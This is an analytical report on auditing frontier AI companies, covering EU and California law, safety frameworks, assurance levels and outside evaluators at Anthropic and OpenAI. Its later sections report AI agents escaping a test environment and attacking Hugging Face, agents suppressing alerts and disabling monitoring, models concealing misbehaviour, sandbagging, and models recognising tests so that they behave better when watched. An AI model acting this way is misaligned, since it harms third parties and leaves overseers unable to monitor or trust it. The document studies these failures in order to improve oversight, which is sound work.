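The exception for similar models makes sense for a small update, since testing it again from scratch would take evaluators away from newer models. It should rarely apply to a company's most capable new model. The other exception is more worrying because a company that offers low fees or little access may find that no good evaluator applies, and then be excused for lacking one. Neither exception leaves the decision entirely to the company, which must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must give the evaluators' findings or the company's reasons for having none, a safeguard that New York's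 hiring law lacked.

The Code describes the evaluators' qualifications in general terms: expertise in the risk, technical skill and adequate information security. No accreditor confirms that evaluators have these qualifications. The company chooses the evaluator and must justify its choice in the report. The evaluation is narrower than a third-party compliance audit because the evaluator tests the model and does not have to give an opinion on whether the company followed the Code as a whole.

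After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of a model and to versions with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for similarly safe models. They may not take legal action against evaluators for publishing their findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as leaving users' confidential data alone. This eases the worry about losing access that Bauer-Kahan described, but a company can still choose a different evaluator next time.

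### What the Commission can check for itself

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, though models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission normally starts by asking for information. A formal request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can ask for the documentation that providers must keep and the results of their safety tests.

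If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate the model, and can demand access to it through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

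Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A company that refuses access to a model or misleads the Commission can be fined on the same scale as one that breaks the underlying rules. Safe Harbor companies, by contrast, faced serious fines only after the FTC had caught them once.

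An evaluator working for the Commission does not depend on the company for fees or permission to test. In this respect, the arrangement resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But the colleges there rechecked a fixed share of the readings, while the AI Act sets no minimum number of evaluations, and the AI Office needs a reason to begin one. A company that expects its written answers to satisfy the Office may therefore expect that no one will test whether they are true.

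## What frontier AI companies claim about their own safety compliance

The European Commission's first evidence about a general-purpose model is usually the company's own written answers. Frontier AI companies make similar statements to customers, the public and, under a 2025 law, the state of California. Anyone can check some of these claims about safety compliance on the company's website. Others depend on records that only the company holds. A few can't be settled by records because they depend on how much risk people should accept.

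### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | What would confirm or refute it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| "We published a framework" | The document, and a list of the topics it must cover | All of it, apart from redactions |
| "We followed it" | Dated test logs, proof of which version of the model the company tested, minutes of the release decision | The company's summary |
| "This model is below a danger threshold" | A repeat of the tests on the same model, with its safeguards off, by people trying to bring out its full ability | Summarised results, and the released model with its safeguards on |
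| "Our safeguards are sufficient" | Determined attempts to get past them, incident records, and an agreed limit on the remaining risk | Any gaps that outsiders find in the released model, and incidents that become public |

Claims about safeguards are the hardest to confirm but can be easy to refute. One user who gets past a filter and publishes the result has shown a gap, while a thousand failed attempts don't prove that there are none. Complete records could confirm or refute a company's claim that it followed a framework, but outsiders without those records have little basis for questioning it. Employees are much better placed to do so.

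A model may score low on a test for dangerous abilities because it lacks them, because the testers failed to bring them out, or because it concealed them, which researchers call sandbagging. A company can avoid this problem by adding stricter safeguards instead of claiming that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4. This approach depends on the safeguards being good enough.

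### What SB 53 makes companies publish

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The enacted text requires these companies to publish a safety framework and comply with it (State of California, *California SB 53*, 2025).

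The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models, outside assessors, and risks from models that the company uses internally. The law does not set any thresholds or require a company to hire an assessor. A company that gave outside assessors a very small role would probably satisfy this part of the law if it described that role accurately.

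| What the company must produce | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Reviewed at least yearly; material changes published with a justification within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report, which can be part of a system card (the document describing a new model) | By the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
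| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | The same office, which publishes anonymised totals yearly from 2027 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The transparency report has to summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else the company did to follow its framework. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

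SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about compliance with the framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Under the deception law behind Safe Harbor, a company that published no policy might avoid FTC enforcement. California's law closes that gap by making it a violation not to publish a framework. But a company can still protect itself by promising little, because the law penalizes breaking a framework, not writing a vague one.

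Nobody outside the company has to compare its framework with its conduct, or its summaries with the underlying test results. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law does not require it to approve frameworks or inspect tests. The company also decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years, which could help a later investigator.

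The law relies heavily on employees to reveal when a company has broken its promises. Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Large companies must also give them a way to report anonymously within the company and monthly updates on any investigation.

### The audit duty that disappeared

California legislators had twice considered mandatory audits. The 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor to check their compliance with the law, under standards set by a new state board. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

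The second attempt came in July 2025, in an analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The committee's amendments would have required a yearly third-party audit of whether each large developer had complied with its own safety protocol. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

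According to the California Legislature, SB 53 was amended into its present form on 5 September 2025. The law enacted later that month does not require audits. It also requires companies to disclose less about outside assessments than the July version of the bill, which would have made them disclose how much access assessors had before release, whether the assessors were independent, and what limits the company placed on their work. The July version would also have barred contracts that stopped outside assessors from taking information to the attorney general. The enacted law gives this protection only to employees.

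California's proposed delay of a little over four years between enactment and the first compulsory audits was not unreasonable, since the EU's cybersecurity scheme and the American defence scheme each took longer to produce a certificate. However, the first audits under the Digital Services Act took about half the proposed time, without accredited auditors. California could have required audits sooner if it had been willing to accept as much variation in method as there was in those audits.

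### What the frameworks commit companies to

An auditor who checks a company against its own framework can be only as strict as that framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks that twelve companies had published since the 2024 AI Seoul Summit on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives reasons, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement for each score.

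Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%.

| Area | Score from combining the best existing commitments | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks them) | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment of risks (safeguards) | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
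| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 39% | 17% |

Outsiders can hold a company accountable only if they can tell when it has broken a commitment, and few of the companies' commitments allowed this. Most companies qualified important actions, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so they could all lower their standards together. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to an executive risk officer's.

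The low totals should be interpreted with care. Stelling and colleagues did the work at SaferAI, whose researchers had earlier proposed the risk-management model behind the criteria, so a company that disagrees with that model will score badly. They acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. They scored whether a commitment was present, and warn that documents may not reflect practice. A company might test its models thoroughly despite having a thin framework, or ignore a good one.

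The scores also describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI revised theirs in 2026, so their scores may be out of date. According to Stelling and colleagues, some earlier revisions weakened commitments without a clear justification. SB 53 now requires large companies to publish a justification for material changes, but nobody has to accept it before the change takes effect.

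### One sentence, taken apart

Suppose a system card contains this invented sentence: "Before release we tested the model for biological risk under our framework, found it below our danger threshold, and confirmed that our safeguards keep the remaining risk acceptable." Suppose also that the threshold is a score of 50 out of 100, that the model scored 41, and that testers failed in 300 attempts to get past the safeguards. The sentence then contains at least eight statements:

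| Statement | Kind | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework in force at the time required this test | Record | Read the dated version |
| The company finished the test before release | Record | Compare the test log with the release date |
| The company tested the version it released | Record | Compare the digital fingerprints of the two files |
| The model scored 41 | Measurement | Run the test again |
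| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Judgement | Let a second team try; a much higher score would refute it |
| A score below 50 means little danger | Judgement | Ask experts to examine the reasoning behind the threshold |
| The safeguards stopped all 300 attempts | Measurement | Repeat the attempts and try new ones |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Judgement | Compare it with an agreed limit, if there is one |

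An auditor with access to the company's files could settle the three matters of record in days. The measurements take longer, and they support less than the sentence suggests. If every attempt has the same chance p of getting past the safeguards, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 fail is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If safeguards fail once in a hundred attempts (p = 1%), the chance of a perfect result is about 5%, so the result is just about compatible with that failure rate. About 100 of every 10,000 attacks would then succeed. The calculation also assumes that attackers use the same methods as the testers, but real attackers could invent better ones.

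A hundred successes might be tolerable if the attackers get rude jokes, but not if they get instructions for growing a pathogen. More testing would give a better estimate of the number, but would not determine what the limit should be.

### Why procedures can be certified first

Checking whether a company followed its own rules is procedural compliance, and checking whether the resulting risk is low enough is substantive compliance. The framework that Stelling and colleagues recommend would connect the two. If a measure of danger reaches a stated level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a matching level, and the company must show that this keeps the remaining risk within a stated tolerance:

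danger ≥ D → safeguards ≥ S → remaining risk ≤ R

Once a company has written D and S as numbers, an auditor can check whether it acted on them. R is much harder to check. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their limits often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. A certifier who had to approve the remaining risk would first have to choose the limit, which is the job of a legislator or scheme owner.

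Combined, the best existing commitments score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that researchers are still developing. Certifiers could similarly reuse information security methods for ISO/IEC 42001, which made certification quick.

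A procedural certificate does not show that a model is safe, and it would reward a company for keeping easy promises. A scheme owner could reduce this problem by setting minimum requirements for frameworks, such as numerical thresholds and a named person with the power to stop a release. Without such requirements, even a procedural audit may have little to check, because a company that says it "may consider" a pause keeps its promise whatever it does.

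### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a closed testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, for about two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) announced his demand for more information about this and other incidents. He sued about six weeks later, on 16 November.

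The central allegation in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that OpenAI gave the public misleading assurances that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

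OpenAI replies that California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments.

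The reply is stronger against the charge of unusual recklessness than against that of deception. If other companies have the same problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than they were, but its assurances could still have been wrong. Much will depend on their exact wording. OpenAI may well have kept a promise to monitor agents, and records can show whether it did. If OpenAI promised that the test environment was strong enough to hold them, the attack proved that judgement wrong, but the state would still have to persuade the court that the promise was misleading when OpenAI made it.

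"Oversight" is also a vague term. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. Such monitoring can run constantly without any person watching. It can also fail. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press.

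The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been since the attack. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI points to its published reports. Both accounts could be true, since a company can explain one attack at length and say little about other incidents. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that these are self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks.

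The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance. Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be

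80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The court could count violations quite differently. A sum of that size would hardly affect OpenAI, so the orders matter more. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Under the law, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July 2025 version of the bill would also have counted loss of control that damaged money or property rights.

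Newsom proposed widening the disclosure rules two days after Bonta sued. His 85-page plan would extend them to loss-of-control cases such as the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*. The plan also seeks to ensure that the organisations auditing frontier AI companies assess risks accurately instead of treating audits as a formality.

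## What an audit of a frontier AI company involves

Under Newsom's plan, auditors would assess a frontier AI company's risks accurately, which requires evidence from inside the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed what auditors should examine, how much access they need and how confident they could be in their conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices, on terms that vary widely.

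### The company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour (such as a model pursuing the wrong goal), theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. For each risk, the auditor checks the company's claims and judges its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. This goes further than the procedural audit that California legislators considered, because a company that fully followed a lax policy could still get a bad report from Brundage and colleagues' auditor.

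An auditor who examines only one model can assess it correctly and still miss the danger. Suppose an auditor finds that a public chatbot refuses every request for help with a cyberattack. The company may run a research version internally that doesn't refuse. The company may also loosen a filter or give the chatbot a new tool the week after the test. Software that chains many small steps may get a model to do harmful work that it refuses to do in a chat. A thief who copies the model can run it without the company's filters, and at least two frontier companies have had AI research secrets stolen.

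The auditor also examines the company's computing hardware and how the company makes decisions. If the company can't account for all its computing power, it may have trained a model that the auditor doesn't know about. Interviews can help the auditor learn who wrote a document and what pressure they were under, and so better judge how far to trust it.

### Four levels of assurance

Accountants distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for the same purpose:

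| Level | Length | Main evidence | What it should catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests on several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; anything the company conceals |
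| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to several systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use and release decisions; interviews across departments | Carelessness; test results picked because they look good; policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large training runs that the company did not disclose | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
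| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering, from the hardware up; several independently chosen teams; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Suppose a company says that a model scored 41 on a danger test with a threshold of 50. At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests on the model for a few weeks but largely takes the company's word about everything else. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads the record of the release decision, and checks that the company tested the model it later released. At AAL-3, the auditor watches the training and the release decision as they happen. At AAL-4, the auditor would not have to trust the company's records, because the computers would keep logs that the company could not secretly alter.

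The levels measure how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable, because evaluators had already run early pilots, but none of the higher levels. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and agreed on standard methods. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but both dates are uncertain and assume large investments soon, since some of the necessary technology still needs research. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

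Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Some of the co-authors worked at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have since agreed to assess OpenAI. They have a stake in demand for audits, but they know better than most people what companies let evaluators see.

The dates don't allow for the time needed to set up accreditation for auditors. From AAL-2 upwards, the design called for auditors with an accreditation that nobody yet offered. Under the GDPR, that step took most of 20 months.

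### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has checked several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models pose little danger. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to autonomously take actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report and other internal material, received written answers to questions, and interviewed key employees. However, it had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and its methods would not have held up if the company had set out to deceive it.

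METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the later version generally presented the evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. METR also assessed the passages that Anthropic planned to cut from the public version, which is useful because readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the missing text matters.

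The next review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published the original review in May, together with an updated version that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes to the report and reached the same conclusion. METR's criticism was of Anthropic's argument and does not show that the risk is high.

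In November METR published two more reports on Anthropic. METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and found that the public one understated the acceleration.

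Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it. He may be right about competitors, but the public still has to trust METR on part of the finding, much as it previously had to trust Anthropic.

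These reviews compare well with the audits of online platforms. X replaced the auditor that criticised it, whereas Anthropic gave METR more access after the harsh review in May. METR also takes no payment for its work, so Anthropic had no fee to withdraw. But this is only one relationship, with a willing company that could have ended it at any time.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from another non-profit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and returned twice, for a total of six days. That is far less than the few weeks typically needed for an AAL-1 audit, which covers a single system.

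The researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their August report that these agents are much less reliable than human researchers and have much worse judgement. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. He also said that researchers lack good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together. More days on site would have helped with the unreliable output, but understanding groups of agents requires better methods.

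An auditor who must rely on AI analysis can at least have people check a random sample of the agents' findings against the original records and publish the error rate. The colleges in Gujarat similarly rechecked a fifth of the auditors' readings.

The inquiry resembled an accident investigation more than an audit. The researchers were reconstructing one incident, and six days would not have been enough to judge OpenAI's safety practices as a whole. Independence is also a question, even without fees. Boston 25 News reports that AI companies have given METR tokens, which are units of paid use of their models, and that METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company that withdrew its tokens would raise METR's costs.

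### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access to its systems, documents and staff. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such evaluators. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks.

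The negotiations were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites an earlier Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open and settled on three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The highest tier adds employee-level access.

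| | METR | SecureBio | Accenture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and Anthropic's practices | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Testing models and safeguards, and assessing whether models behave as intended |
| Duration | – | – | Investment planned over five years |
| Systems seen | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | What a narrow investigation needs | Less than METR so far |
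| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague | – | – |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object in public | Anthropic must approve publication | – |
| Payment | METR uses its own funds | – | Anthropic pays |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Needs approval | More limited rights than METR's |

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the exception for model architecture, the basic design of a model, exists because Anthropic worries that METR's staff, who may also work with other AI companies, could leak details. METR has therefore separated its six people at Anthropic from colleagues on other projects, and Anthropic may still share details of the architecture when a question depends on them. The worry is plausible, since METR disclosed in August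 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models.

METR's arrangement gives it most of the access that assurance level 2 (AAL-2) requires. The arrangement can't reach AAL-3 while Anthropic withholds the architecture, because AAL-3 auditors have full access to every model.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a regulator sends the examiners, and the bank cannot choose them or ask them to leave.

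Accenture's independence is easier to question than METR's. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that, at a minimum, AI companies should not own, govern or do other significant business with their evaluators, and that no payment should depend on what evaluators find. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so to meet those conditions it must show that none of this work ties it commercially to Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence too, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives.

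Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, or about $400 million a year combined. That would pay for 400 AAL-2 audits a year at $1 million each, so money is unlikely to limit this kind of evaluation. Finding enough qualified people with no ties to the companies will probably be harder.

### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had matched Amodei's promise in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, Transluce is a non-profit lab that investigates model behaviour, and Goodfire makes tools for examining what happens inside a model. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

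ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the four projects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes other terms.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
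| Scope | Whether models subvert control, and whether safeguards would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed in outline | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
| Duration | Four months, six people | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Systems seen | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems | Versions of the model saved during the run, its output, monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts | "Deep access", not defined |
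| Staff interviews | Approved staff; others on request | – | Approved researchers | – |
| Redactions | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | – | Intellectual property and other non-public information | – |
| Payment | – | None accepted | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | – |
| Publication | Two reports | – | One report, on released models only; an OpenAI oversight committee sees everything | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

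Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying, so it has more freedom than an evaluator who must answer fixed questions.

Two of the four organisations, Goodfire and Apollo, would have trouble meeting ISO/IEC 17065, which bars certifiers from designing what they certify or advising their clients. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug its training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks like contract work. He adds that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Apollo helped OpenAI develop a method in 2025 for training models not to scheme. It will now assess, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert control. Apollo may be the best-qualified organisation to judge this, but it has a reason to hope its own method worked.

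### How far OpenAI's terms fall short

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators. He still considers Altman's promise unmet.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an employee who doubts a test might well tell a colleague long before putting it in a report.

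Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can also approve individual evaluators and withhold information on grounds such as security and intellectual property. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer. But Transluce confirms that OpenAI must approve its embedded staff, and says that OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable as long as OpenAI doesn't use them to keep out anyone it expects to be critical.

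OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, which answers part of the criticism, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant the request. The lack of standards is a weaker defence, because in October METR had proposed private staff interviews, timely publication, and access to code and infrastructure close to what an employee has. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than this. Anthropic gave METR broader access despite the same lack of standards.

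Two of the publication rules could matter even more than the access. Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that the company skipped a safety test. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps by finding a gap in the test log. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

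Under the other rule, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Experimental models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so Transluce's public report will not cover the kind of model behind OpenAI's worst known incident. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo and METR will also study unreleased models, so some of this information may reach the public through them.

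OpenAI's terms are better in some respects than the criticism suggests. Transluce can take a dispute directly to the committee, and will publish what access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. OpenAI also says assessors will get source code where an evaluation needs it, while Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, which should show whether the access does deepen.

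### No agreed pass mark

These evaluators will publish reports, not certificates. In a report, they can describe the evidence as strong on one point and weak on another, whereas a certifier has to give a yes or a no. Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 justified the words "very low", and there was no agreed limit that could settle the matter. The assurance levels don't provide one, because they only indicate how much work an auditor has done.

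Early attempts to standardise the evaluators' side of the work include AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions. Transluce will use it to describe its working conditions. Such a standard would help an accreditor judge whether an evaluator had enough freedom and access, but a certifier would also need criteria for the AI company itself.

### When a model recognises the test

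Unlike a kettle in a testing laboratory, an AI model may recognise that someone is testing it and behave better than usual. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with Apollo in which the researchers trained two models to read and reason about rules against scheming. After the training, the rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to a task, fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other.

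That looks like a great success, but OpenAI warned that the models might have become better at recognising tests, which could account for part of the fall. A simple calculation shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share q of ordinary tasks, recognises a share r of tests, and behaves perfectly in those. The auditor then measures

observed rate = (1 − r) × q

If the model misbehaves in 1% of tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, the auditor observes a misbehaviour rate of 0.1%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the auditor more confident in that rate without correcting the error.

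Auditors can study what models do in real work. This is a strong reason to embed evaluators in a company, because outsiders can't see how it uses its models internally. Apollo will look for attempts at subversion during OpenAI's internal use of its models and examine whether the models' reasoning would reveal them. But records of internal use may be incomplete. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as critical security systems.

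### A three-year certificate and a five-month model

Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, announced in January 2025, would last until about January 2028 with the usual three-year term. By September 2026, Anthropic had already released at least four versions of its Opus model: Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.6 and 5.5. That is one every five months or so, and at the same pace a three-year certificate would span

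36 ÷ 5 ≈ 7

new versions. The true number is higher, because the four versions are not a complete list.

A certificate for a single model would have the opposite problem. If an AAL-2 audit takes three months and begins on the day of release, the auditor finishes about two months before the company releases the next version. Apollo's project at OpenAI will take four months, and an audit of that length would leave about one month. Embedded evaluators can avoid some of this delay by starting while the company is still training the model.

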